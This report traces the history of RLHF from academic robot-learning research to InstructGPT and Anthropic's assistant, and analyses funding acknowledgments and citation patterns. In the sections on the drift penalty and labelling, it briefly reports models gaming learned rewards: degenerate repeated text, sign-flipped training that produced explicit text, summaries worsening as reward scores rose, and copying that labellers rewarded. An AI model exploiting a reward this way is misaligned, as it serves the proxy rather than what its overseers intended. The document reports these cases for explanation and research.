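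The preprint also discusses COACH and describes the 2017 method as a possible instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The related-work section in the proceedings mentions neither, so someone tracing the influence of Berkeley's work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would reach different conclusions from the two texts. Even the preprint's description is weak evidence of influence, because it concerns how the method could be classified rather than where it came from. Both versions contain the acknowledgement to Akrour's group and the same claim about scale.

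### Keeping each update small

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train an agent using the rewards from a reward model. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, designed it to prevent a common failure, in which an update changes the policy so much that the agent gets worse. This can happen because the agent estimates each action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour from experience collected with its current policy, and the estimates are reliable only for policies close to that one. After a bad update, the agent collects its next batch of experience with a worse policy.

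TRPO therefore looks for the best update within a limited distance:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

The fraction is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, $A$ is the estimated advantage, and $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change. The algorithm learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and to play Atari games from screen images.

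Enforcing the limit takes complicated mathematics, and TRPO doesn't work with some common designs of neural network. John Schulman, its first author, later moved to OpenAI, where he and four colleagues developed a simpler replacement, proximal policy optimization (PPO). As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, explain, PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective:

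$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of new to old probability, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose a good action had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2, and raising it further doesn't improve the objective until the algorithm has collected new experience. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. The best version with a fixed penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averaged 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the agent ended up much worse than when it started.

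PPO became the optimiser for the language models described below. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that proposes an alternative, still describes PPO as a way to approximate TRPO's limit with less computation. Both algorithms were developed on simulated robot control and Atari games, with rewards that programmers had written. They therefore link RLHF to robotics independently of the research on human teachers.

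### From clips to whole answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) took the method from games to text. All eight authors were at OpenAI, and three of them, Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2017 experiment. The team used a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They trained it to continue passages from novels in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

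Applying the method to text required a policy that could already write competently. A simulated robot can start with random movements because a person can tell which are slightly better, but random words would give a person almost nothing to choose between. Ziegler and colleagues therefore started from a model that had already learned to predict text. They built the reward model from the same network, since scoring text also requires language ability. The style tasks then needed very little feedback. After 5,000 human choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. They also preferred its happy continuations to those of a model trained on an automatic measure of sentiment 77% of the time.

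People also compared whole outputs instead of short excerpts, because a few words seldom show whether a summary is any good, whereas two seconds of a game can show a ship exploding. They read a passage and picked the best of four outputs, which spread the effort of reading the passage over more options. The formula for their choices is the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two. The reward model scored each complete output, not its individual words.

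The language work returned to comparing whole outputs, as Akrour's group had done with whole runs, instead of short clips like Wilson's. It had the same weakness as the work by Akrour's group, because a comparison doesn't show which part of the output determined the choice.

### Holding the model near its starting point

To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

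$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

On average, the logarithm equals the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term in the usual RLHF objective. For news summaries, $\beta$ was 0.1. A summary that had become 1,000 times as likely as under the starting model therefore lost about 0.69 points, so training would favour it only if its score from the reward model made up for the loss. Without any penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty kept the text coherent, which the raters had not checked because they judged only the style of the continuations.

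Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it to fine-tune models that generated melodies (2017) and dialogue (2019). The 2017 paper was written by researchers from Google and several universities. Roboticists had used similar limits for similar reasons. Schulman and colleagues mention a 2014 method by Levine and Abbeel that kept a policy within the region where a learned model of the robot's movements was valid. A learned reward is also valid only within a limited region, but the language-model papers cite Jaques's work for the penalty. The robotics method is therefore better evidence that the two fields had similar ideas than that language-model researchers took the penalty from robotics.

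The penalty also reduced the need for fresh feedback, which had been essential in the 2017 experiment. For the style tasks, comparisons of the original model's outputs worked as well as comparisons collected throughout training. For summaries, fresh comparisons still helped, but collecting them continuously made the software fragile and made poor labelling hard to catch. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead.

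One accident showed the risk of training a model with no person watching. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward and, by chance, that of the penalty, so the model stayed fluent while producing the opposite of what raters wanted. Because the instructions told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. A TAMER trainer watching the agent would have noticed within minutes. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting labellers stop the process, as Toyota workers can halt the production line by pulling a cord.

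If the penalty is too weak, the original problem remains. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even as the reward model's scores rose, and eventually those scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

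### Hiring the judges

For the 2019 experiments, the labelling company Scale AI supplied the human choices, 60,000 of them for the largest summarization runs. The summarization model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Labellers still preferred its summaries to those written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, and they liked a copy of the source's first three sentences even better.

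Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to tell that a summary was accurate. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers had meant by a good summary. When choosing among four options, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. Random choice would produce agreement 25% of the time.

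An earlier version of the system had asked labellers to rate text from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted during training as they adjusted to the changing quality of the text. MacGlashan and colleagues had also found such shifts among people training a virtual dog. These shifts are a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the labelling itself. They recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, trained them with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). Labellers and researchers were choosing between two summaries, so chance agreement would be 50%, and the figures are not directly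 comparable with those from 2019.

The project collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, beat them 43% of the time. Part of the feedback model's advantage came from writing longer summaries, but the largest feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

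The better summaries took more labour and computing than earlier work. Labelling took thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations for comparison. Their results therefore show that training on feedback worked better than imitating existing Reddit summaries, but not that it was the best use of the labellers' time.

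### InstructGPT

Summarization is a single task with a fairly clear standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to the requests customers made to OpenAI's language models, from brainstorming to writing stories. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a test of how well they spotted harmful text. The imitation stage used the contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

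To train the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model quickly overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Most of the answers came from models that had been through only the imitation stage, so the feedback was tied much less closely to the changing policy than in 2017.

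The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. In tasks that required using only information from a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But fine-tuning lowered scores on some standard language tests, and the researchers had to add ordinary text prediction to the training to limit the decline.

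Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model's appeal was not limited to the labellers who trained it. But labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and a single reward model had to represent them all. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

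### Where the components came from

The papers describe the method's origins differently, although Christiano co-wrote all of them. The 2017 paper names Akrour's group. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to "learning to rank", a field that orders search results using people's judgements or clicks, and mention the 2017 agents as related research. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and cite the 2017 paper. A reader who starts from InstructGPT therefore has to go through the 2017 paper to find the academic work on robot learning.

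Search ranking is an alternative source for the idea of fitting scores to human choices, though it does not train an agent to maximize those scores. Ziegler and colleagues also describe concurrent summarization work by Florian Böhm and co-authors, who learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and then optimized it with reinforcement learning.

The table lists the earliest source found for each component. An early date shows only that an idea was available. Labelling is the least clear-cut case. Universities had already paid volunteers to train agents and recruited trainers online, but only for single experiments. The companies built a trained workforce, checked its work continuously, and could use its judgements to train one model after another.

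| Component | Earliest source found | Academic or industrial | Form in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison query | Akrour's and Cheng's groups, 2011; short clips from Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Academic | Rankings of four to nine whole answers |
| Reward model | Knox and Stone, 2008, from numerical feedback; Akrour and colleagues, 2011, from comparisons | Academic | A language model that outputs one score per answer |
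| Active selection | Wilson and colleagues, and Akrour and colleagues, both 2012 | Academic | None |
| Optimiser | TRPO, Schulman and colleagues, 2015; PPO, Schulman and colleagues, 2017 | TRPO academic, PPO industrial | PPO |
| Drift penalty | Jaques and co-authors, 2017 | Mixed | Penalty for moving away from the model after imitation |
| Labelling operation | Contractors, Christiano and colleagues, 2017; a labelling company, Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Industrial | About 40 screened contractors |

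## What the funding acknowledgments show

The table below lists the funding acknowledgments from ten university papers. It also includes three papers from laboratories outside universities. Researchers at these laboratories seldom have a grant to declare, so the table lists their employer instead.

| Paper | Sponsors named, or employer | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues, 2000 (Cobot) | AT&T Labs (employer) | Private |
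| Abbeel and Ng, 2004 | DARPA and the Department of the Interior, contract NBCHD030010 | Public |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | None | Not stated |
| Knox and Stone, 2008 (TAMER) | NSF CAREER award IIS-0237699; DARPA's Bootstrap Learning programme | Public |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | EU project Symbrion, FET IP 216342; French National Research Agency (ANR), ANR-08-BLAN-0178-01 | Public |
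| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 (*APRIL*) | The same two grants | Public |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Office of Naval Research, N00014-11-1-0106 | Public |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | German Research Foundation (DFG), no number | Public |
| Schulman and colleagues, 2015 (TRPO) | Office of Naval Research, Young Investigator Award and N00014-11-1-0688; DARPA Young Faculty Award; Army Research Office, MAST programme | Public |
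| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | DARPA's SIMPLEX programme; Defense Sciences Office, N66001-15-2-4048; NSF fellowship; Berkeley Deep Drive; Center for Human-Compatible AI; Future of Life Institute | Mixed |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017 (COACH) | Support for one laboratory: NASA, NNX16CD07C; NSF, IIS-1149917 and IIS-1643614; US Department of Agriculture, 2014-67021-22174 | Public |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind (employers) | Private |
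| Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017 (PPO) | OpenAI (employer) | Private |

Nine of the ten university papers name a public sponsor. Public grants pay for much of academic computer science, so ten robotics papers picked at random from the same years might well have a similar count.

The table is more useful for tracing particular components. EU and French money supported the first reward model fitted to comparisons between runs of behaviour. NSF and DARPA supported TAMER's reward model. The Office of Naval Research supported Wilson's use of short clips, and it also supported TRPO, along with DARPA and the Army. The link to public funding is less clear for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, whose inventors worked at Google and several universities. There is no such link for the labelling operation, which companies built and paid for.

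Some of these grants are closely connected to the 2017 experiment, which used TRPO and, according to the paper describing it, followed *APRIL* and Wilson's work.

### A project to build robot swarms

Symbrion shows how indirectly a grant can lead to a method. The project ran from February 2008 to January 2013 under the EU's Seventh Framework Programme. FET in its grant number stands for Future and Emerging Technologies, the EU's scheme for long-range research. LRI, the computer science laboratory at Paris-Sud, describes ten partners on its page about the grant, *SYMBRION*, and names Sergey Kornienko of the University of Stuttgart as coordinator. Some partners worked on the robots' electronics and mechanics, and others on evolutionary biology or computer systems inspired by it.

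Their stated aim was to design autonomous swarm robots, developing the hardware and software together. The software was to learn on two timescales, by evolution and while the robots were operating. The description doesn't mention human teachers.

Marc Schoenauer was the principal investigator for the Paris group, Michèle Sebag took part, and the project paid Riad Akrour. These three wrote the 2011 paper, on a problem that came directly from the project's subject. Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher’s values and mistakes*, a talk in Reykjavik that September, compared ways of training a robot by what each one needs. Sebag ruled out inverse reinforcement learning with the line "No demonstrations in swarm robotics" and turned to preferences instead. Akrour and colleagues had already given the same reason in the 2011 paper, so Sebag did not add it in hindsight.

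The swarm also shaped the design, because each small robot had to compute the learned utility on board. Akrour and colleagues compared this utility to a built-in system of values. They suggested that a robot might later use it to adjust its behaviour as its motors wore out, which would be useful in a swarm but has no obvious use in a chatbot.

The work then moved partly away from swarms. *APRIL* carries the same acknowledgment word for word, but its tests were the mountain car and the simulated cancer treatment, so money for robot swarms helped pay for an algorithm that chose drug doses. The group returned to a swarm task, docking, in 2013, but Sebag still listed the extension to swarms as future work that September, eight months after Symbrion had ended. *Programming by Feedback*, the other paper whose approach Christiano and colleagues said they had followed, came out in 2014. An evaluator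 checking in January 2013 whether preference learning had produced a working swarm would have found little to report, and would have had no reason to consider its use in language models.

The acknowledgments don't show how much the EU spent on preference learning, and the LRI page gives no budget. Even Symbrion's total budget would be a poor guide, because it would include the robots' electronics and the biologists' work. The French grant funded Sydinmalas, a Franco-Japanese project. BLAN in the grant number refers to ANR's "Blanc" programme, which was open to proposals on any subject.

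### Teachable software, and awards to individuals

DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office ran Bootstrap Learning, a programme on software that people could teach, much as they would teach a student, instead of programming it. TAMER fits that aim far better than preference learning fitted Symbrion's aim. Knox and Stone complained that people passed knowledge to learning agents mostly by writing code, which was slow and excluded anyone without technical training.

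They also thought the existing alternatives required too much skill from the teacher. Many systems that accepted advice required the teacher to write it in a scripting or programming language. Demonstration was impractical for tasks such as flying a simulated helicopter, where the teacher first had to become an expert. The acknowledgment doesn't give the dates or amount of DARPA's support, and it describes DARPA and NSF together as funding the research "in part".

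The NSF award was much less specific. CAREER awards support several years of research and teaching by junior faculty. Stone presumably held this one, since Knox did not complete his doctorate until 2012. NSF numbers its proposals by year, so IIS-0237699 dates from about 2002, some six years before TAMER appeared. Its reviewers are therefore very unlikely to have had TAMER in mind.

Two of the awards that supported TRPO also went to an individual, probably Pieter Abbeel, one of its authors. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged a Young Investigator award from the Office of Naval Research and a Young Faculty Award from DARPA. Abbeel's biography in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), a proposal for a research contest, lists an award of each kind.

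Abbeel co-wrote three of the papers in the table, and all three acknowledge DARPA funding. The first, the 2004 work on apprenticeship learning, dates from Abbeel's time as a graduate student at Stanford. TRPO and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came more than a decade later, when Abbeel was a professor at Berkeley. DARPA funded one paper through a contract, one through a personal award and one through a programme on scientific discovery. Examining each grant separately would not reveal that the agency had supported the same researcher's work on very different algorithms.

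### Companies and donors

The first and last projects in the table, Cobot in 2000 and the experiment on human preferences in 2017, both had private funding. At the time of the 2017 experiment, OpenAI was still a non-profit that relied on donors, so philanthropy and Google both helped pay for this work, which brought the academic components together at scale.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had the most complicated mix of funders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged public funding from DARPA's programme on Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery (SIMPLEX), a Defense Sciences Office contract, and an NSF fellowship that supported Hadfield-Menell personally. They also acknowledged Berkeley Deep Drive, a university centre with corporate sponsors; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies; and the Center for Human-Compatible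 AI, which co-author Stuart Russell directs.

Tallying three public sponsors against three others may count the same money twice, because the Defense Sciences Office is part of DARPA and the contract may be the SIMPLEX money under another name. The entries also aren't comparable in size, since a fellowship supports one student while a research contract may support a whole group. The acknowledgment gives no amounts for either.

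### Whether anyone was paying for alignment

None of the programmes named before 2016 was about alignment. Symbrion was about swarms, Bootstrap Learning was about teachable software, and the Army's Micro Autonomous Systems and Technology (MAST) programme was about small robots. The personal awards and the open French grant left the choice of topic largely to the researchers. The acknowledgments list Abbeel and Ng's contract and Wilson's Navy grant by number, without stating their purpose.

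The researchers' own reasons were mostly practical as well. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend routes to drivers and warn them of traffic ahead. They also imagined a hybrid car that managed its battery according to the predicted route, and a house that adjusted its temperature before the driver got home. Knox and Stone stressed fast learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error can wear out a robot or lose money while it is still bad at the task.

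Even so, some of this work addressed a problem that alignment researchers would recognize. Knox and Stone noted that when an agent serves people, the correct policy sometimes depends on a particular person's preferences. In their framework, TAMER, behaviour was correct if and only if the trainer judged it so, which is close to the aim of making AI systems do what people want. They did not raise the concern that a system might be capable enough to cause serious harm by pursuing the wrong goal, and they had little reason to, since their agent was learning Tetris. The funders were paying for research on how to tell a machine what you want, which later became part of alignment, but not for work to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

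Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as work on alignment, and it cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines smarter than people. Two of its sponsors, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, existed at least partly to support such work, and neither was a government agency. DARPA also funded it through a programme whose title concerned scientific discovery.

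A programme's title is only weak evidence of what its managers wanted, because they may have valued the work for reasons the title doesn't reflect. Researchers also describe their plans in terms that suit the funding call they are answering, so even the original proposals would not fully show what either side had in mind.

### What acknowledgments leave out

None of the acknowledgments in the table includes the amount of funding, and several describe it only as partial support. A reader cannot tell whether a sponsor paid a student's salary for three years or paid for one trip to a conference.

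A bigger problem is that acknowledgments can leave out salaries. Akrour and colleagues were more precise than most, since they stated that Symbrion funded the first author. But the paper gives the other two the same affiliation, a team shared by the university and two French public research bodies, CNRS and Inria. Schoenauer worked for Inria. The French state was therefore paying for senior researchers' time, but the acknowledgment doesn't count that as funding, so the grant numbers understate the public contribution. A company's contribution can also go unrecorded when its staff write a paper with academics.

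A paper with no funding acknowledgment may still have been funded. Ziebart and colleagues named no sponsor, although all four worked at Carnegie Mellon and had GPS records of more than 3,000 hours of taxi driving over 12 weeks. Their conference paper is six pages long, and in a footnote they say they had no space to fully explain one of their methods. They may have cut an acknowledgment for the same reason.

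The funding acknowledgment for COACH depends on the version of the paper. The preprint by MacGlashan and colleagues has none. The version in the conference proceedings states that the research took place "in part" at a robot learning laboratory at Washington State University and lists that laboratory's support, but it names no sponsor for the parts done elsewhere. The list also doesn't show which grant, if any, paid for COACH, so the Department of Agriculture's presence on it doesn't mean that the department chose to fund this research. The evidence for NSF support is stronger, because NSF's public archive of research it has supported holds a copy of the paper.

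Researchers also depend on tools that someone else paid for. Schulman and colleagues thanked Emo Todorov and Yuval Tassa for MuJoCo, the simulator in which TRPO's robots learned to walk, and Fürnkranz and colleagues thanked a computing centre in Frankfurt for its resources. The sponsors of the simulator and the computing centre contributed to the results, but neither paper names them.

The table works backwards from a successful method, so it leaves out grants that led to nothing relevant. This is its most important gap for judging public funding. Suppose an agency made 200 grants for robot learning at $500,000 each, and four of them supported papers that contributed to RLHF. The acknowledgments would identify only those four grants, which cost $2 million in total. But nobody could have picked them out in advance, so the agency had to spend $100 million to get them.

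The other 196 awards may have led to better prosthetic limbs or warehouse robots, or to little of use. To find out, someone would have to take the agency's full list of awards from a given year and trace what each one led to, including those whose papers nobody cites.

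## What citations show

Citation counts would be a misleading measure of what universities contributed to RLHF, because the papers that brought the method to language models cite almost none of the university research that the 2017 experiment drew on.

### Six reference lists

Six papers cover the development from simulated robots to commercial assistants. This report has already discussed four: the 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the work on style and summaries by Ziegler and colleagues and then Stiennon and colleagues, and InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues. The other two are from Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared simple ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement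 Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then trained such an assistant with RLHF, updating its models about once a week as new comparisons came in.

The table shows this report's own count of the references in each list on programs that learn from people's demonstrations, rewards or comparisons. A reference qualifies if its title, or the citing paper's description of it, indicates such a program, even one that learned from simulated people. The count excludes programs that produce, interpret or rank text, because the question is what happened to the older research on robots and agents. It also excludes general models of choice, such as Bradley-Terry, and proposals for supervising future AI systems. The last three columns are based on where the authors worked at the time, and OpenAI counts as a company even for its years as a non-profit.

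| Reference list | All references | Learning from people | University or public institute | Company | Joint or hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 45 | 26 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 48 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 73 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | 48 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 91 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
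| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 2017 list, 58% of the references were about learning from people, and about three-quarters of those came from universities or public institutes. In the later lists, the share never rose much above 10%.

Some of the choices behind these numbers are debatable. Four of the 26 references in the 2017 list are about people choosing among designs or pictures, which is quite different from teaching an agent. Excluding them would lower the count to 22, while adding two papers on dialogue and language games to the original list would raise it to 28. Neither change matters, because the drop after 2017 is so large.

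The number of robotics papers among the 26 is less clear. Only three appeared at a robotics conference or in a robotics journal: two by Daniel and co-authors, and one in which people trained the controller of a powered artificial limb. The number rises to at least eight if we include every paper whose authors had robots in mind or tried their method on one. Akrour and co-authors, for example, wanted to teach swarms of robots, but their papers came out at machine-learning conferences. Sorting papers by the field of the journal or conference would therefore miss much of what robotics contributed.

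### From ten references to two

Only one of the 26 references, a 2016 paper on imitation learning by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, appears in any of the five later lists. Askell and colleagues cite it. By 2019, the reference lists no longer included the papers by Akrour, Wilson, Knox, Fürnkranz and Daniel.

Descriptions of the method's past also changed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that "a long line of work" had studied reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and gave ten references. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues mentioned a "long history" of learning from people through interaction, but in that sentence they cited only papers from 2017 and 2018 that brought the idea to deep learning. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave two references for the method's origins in robots and games, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and a 2018 follow-up, both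 from OpenAI and DeepMind.

Sociologists of science call it obliteration by incorporation when an idea becomes so standard that people stop citing its source. Here, the credit went to a later work, the 2017 paper. Authors could cite it for the whole idea and rely on its reference list to credit earlier research. This isn't dishonest. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, accurately wrote that they were following the 2017 paper when they asked people to pick the best of several answers.

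The 2017 paper soon lost credit in the same way. Askell and colleagues cited it for RLHF in December 2021. Four months later, Bai and colleagues had RLHF in their title but cited the papers by Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang instead of the 2017 paper. They almost certainly knew of it, because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both. The earlier systems that Bai and colleagues cited for training language models on human judgements all came from teams led by companies, so a reader relying on their reference list would conclude that industry had invented the method.

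### A change of subject

The early papers might also have disappeared simply because the subject changed from robots and games to language. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that was not mainly about language, cites the 2017 paper, the framework by Fürnkranz and co-authors, and at least two more of the 26 references. Its first author, Jan Leike, had worked on the 2017 experiment. The early work therefore did not drop out of every paper once there was newer work to cite. An agenda has more reason to survey a whole field than a paper on summarization, which needs most of its references for its own topic.

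The language researchers also cited old papers and papers about robots. Stiennon and colleagues cite five works on ranking search results, the oldest from 1989. They also cite three works on robots or agents that are missing from the 2017 list. They use the DAgger paper by Ross and co-authors to support the claim that a model can go wrong when its own output leads it into situations unlike those it was trained on. They cite a robotics project by Serkan Cabi and co-authors because optimizing a learned reward too hard had worsened behaviour in that project, as it had worsened their own summaries. They cite the third work, by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, in a list of other kinds of human feedback worth trying.

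The DAgger citation shows that OpenAI's researchers knew the roboticists' account of how imitation fails and thought it applied to text. The similarity between the two problems would not be enough to show this.

The change of subject probably explains most of the fall in citations. It does not explain why Ouyang and colleagues, who did write about RLHF's origins in robots and games, started that history in 2017.

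### What absorption does to totals

Suppose paper B takes a method largely from paper A, and 1,000 later papers use the method. Of these, 950 cite only B and 50 cite both. B then has 1,000 citations and A has 51, counting the one from B. This ratio of about 20 to 1 would be the same whether B had taken nine-tenths of the method from A or one-tenth, because it measures which paper later authors found convenient to cite. If a third paper, C, then becomes the standard reference, B's total will also stop reflecting how widely people use its ideas.

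This makes it risky to compare a university's citation total with a company's. In the history of RLHF, a paper from two company laboratories received the credit for earlier work, most of it from universities. The error can just as easily favour universities, when researchers cite a university paper instead of the industrial work that preceded it.

Direct citation counts find too few of a method's sources. An analyst could try to correct for this by following citations backwards. Bai and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues, who cite Christiano and colleagues, who cite Akrour's group, so the connection to Akrour's group takes three steps. But three steps along the same route also lead to Arpad Elo's book on rating chess players and to a study of a website where visitors bred pictures. Following chains of citations finds too many sources, since the website is not a plausible source of Anthropic's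 training method.

The only way to tell the important links from the others is to read what authors wrote about the works they cited.

### What a single citation is worth

A citation count gives every reference the same weight. Christiano and colleagues discuss Akrour's *APRIL* paper on three separate points and mention a 2006 paper on evolutionary design only once, in brackets with three others, but both papers gain one citation.

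A citation count also cannot distinguish works that influenced a paper from works cited as a courtesy. Christiano and colleagues thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts, and one of the ten references on ratings and rankings is to a paper that Pietquin and Piot co-wrote. That paper may have influenced the work, or a reader of the draft may have pointed it out.

A paper can repeat a whole group of references from an earlier one. Stiennon and colleagues cited nine works that had used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation, semantic parsing (turning sentences into a form a computer can act on), story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues listed the same six subjects in the same order and cited the same nine works. The two papers share several authors, so the team most likely reused its own list.

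At least two of the nine are doubtful examples. One is a 2016 translation paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and co-authors, which Stiennon and colleagues also list, a sentence or two later, among works that optimize an automatic score. The other is a paper by Woon Sang Cho and co-authors on writing longer texts. Ziegler and colleagues had already described that paper's reward as a model of coherence learned from existing text, and did not mention human feedback.

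The claim attached to the list also grew stronger. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues said only that human feedback had "also been used" in these areas. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that such work had influenced the research on summarization, including the papers by Ziegler and Stiennon. But one of the nine works listed dates from 2020, so it cannot have influenced Ziegler's 2019 paper. A reader who took the 2022 sentence literally would record an influence that the earlier authors had not claimed.

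The debts stated in the 2017 paper are far more specific, but a database of citations would not record the difference.

### Where histories begin

Published histories of RLHF divide the credit differently, mostly because they start at different points. The survey by Kaufmann and co-authors covers robots and games as well as language models, and traces many of the fundamental techniques to control and robotics. Lambert's book on RLHF focuses on the recent work that led to ChatGPT. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's 2023 history goes further back, to ideas about preferences and control, and discusses the neglect of inverse reinforcement learning, which is also evident in the reference lists.

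These authors mostly agree about what happened. A reader who wants to train a language model needs the recent work in detail and can manage without TAMER, while a survey of human feedback in general would be incomplete without it. But where an account starts largely determines who appears to deserve the credit. In an account that starts with the 2017 experiment, OpenAI and DeepMind do nearly all the work. Starting with TAMER in 2008 adds several of the main components, which universities supplied before either company took part.

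A policymaker who reads only one history could therefore form either view of public research. The survey covers more than language models, so it is the better guide to where the techniques came from, but the book better explains what it took to make them work on text.

### Work that leaves no citation

Researchers can cite only public work, so citation counts put companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI released a test version of the first InstructGPT model to customers in early 2021, but Ouyang and colleagues did not publish their paper until March 2022. For about a year, people could use the model but had no paper to cite for how it worked. Methods that a company never publishes receive no citations, however widely competitors copy the results.

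University research loses credit when its ideas become common knowledge. Askell and colleagues used the roboticists' term "imitation learning" for training a language model on good examples. They compared this with training a model to tell better answers from worse ones. The second approach did much better when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, and about equally well when an answer could only pass or fail. Roboticists had spent years studying when to copy a teacher and when to learn from the teacher's judgements. Askell and colleagues studied the same question in language models, with only a few references to that earlier research.

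People are also harder to classify than papers. The InstructGPT paper lists Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano as authors who did the work at OpenAI but had since left, Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. A database that used their current employers would credit the paper partly to organizations that had no role in it. The table has a column for joint work because some researchers hold two posts at once. Pieter Abbeel, for example, was a professor at Berkeley and also worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote one of the imitation papers in the 2017 list.

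A count by employer also leaves out where researchers learned what they know. TRPO counts as university work and PPO as company work, although Schulman was the first author of both papers.

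## What the participants say, and whether companies would have got there anyway

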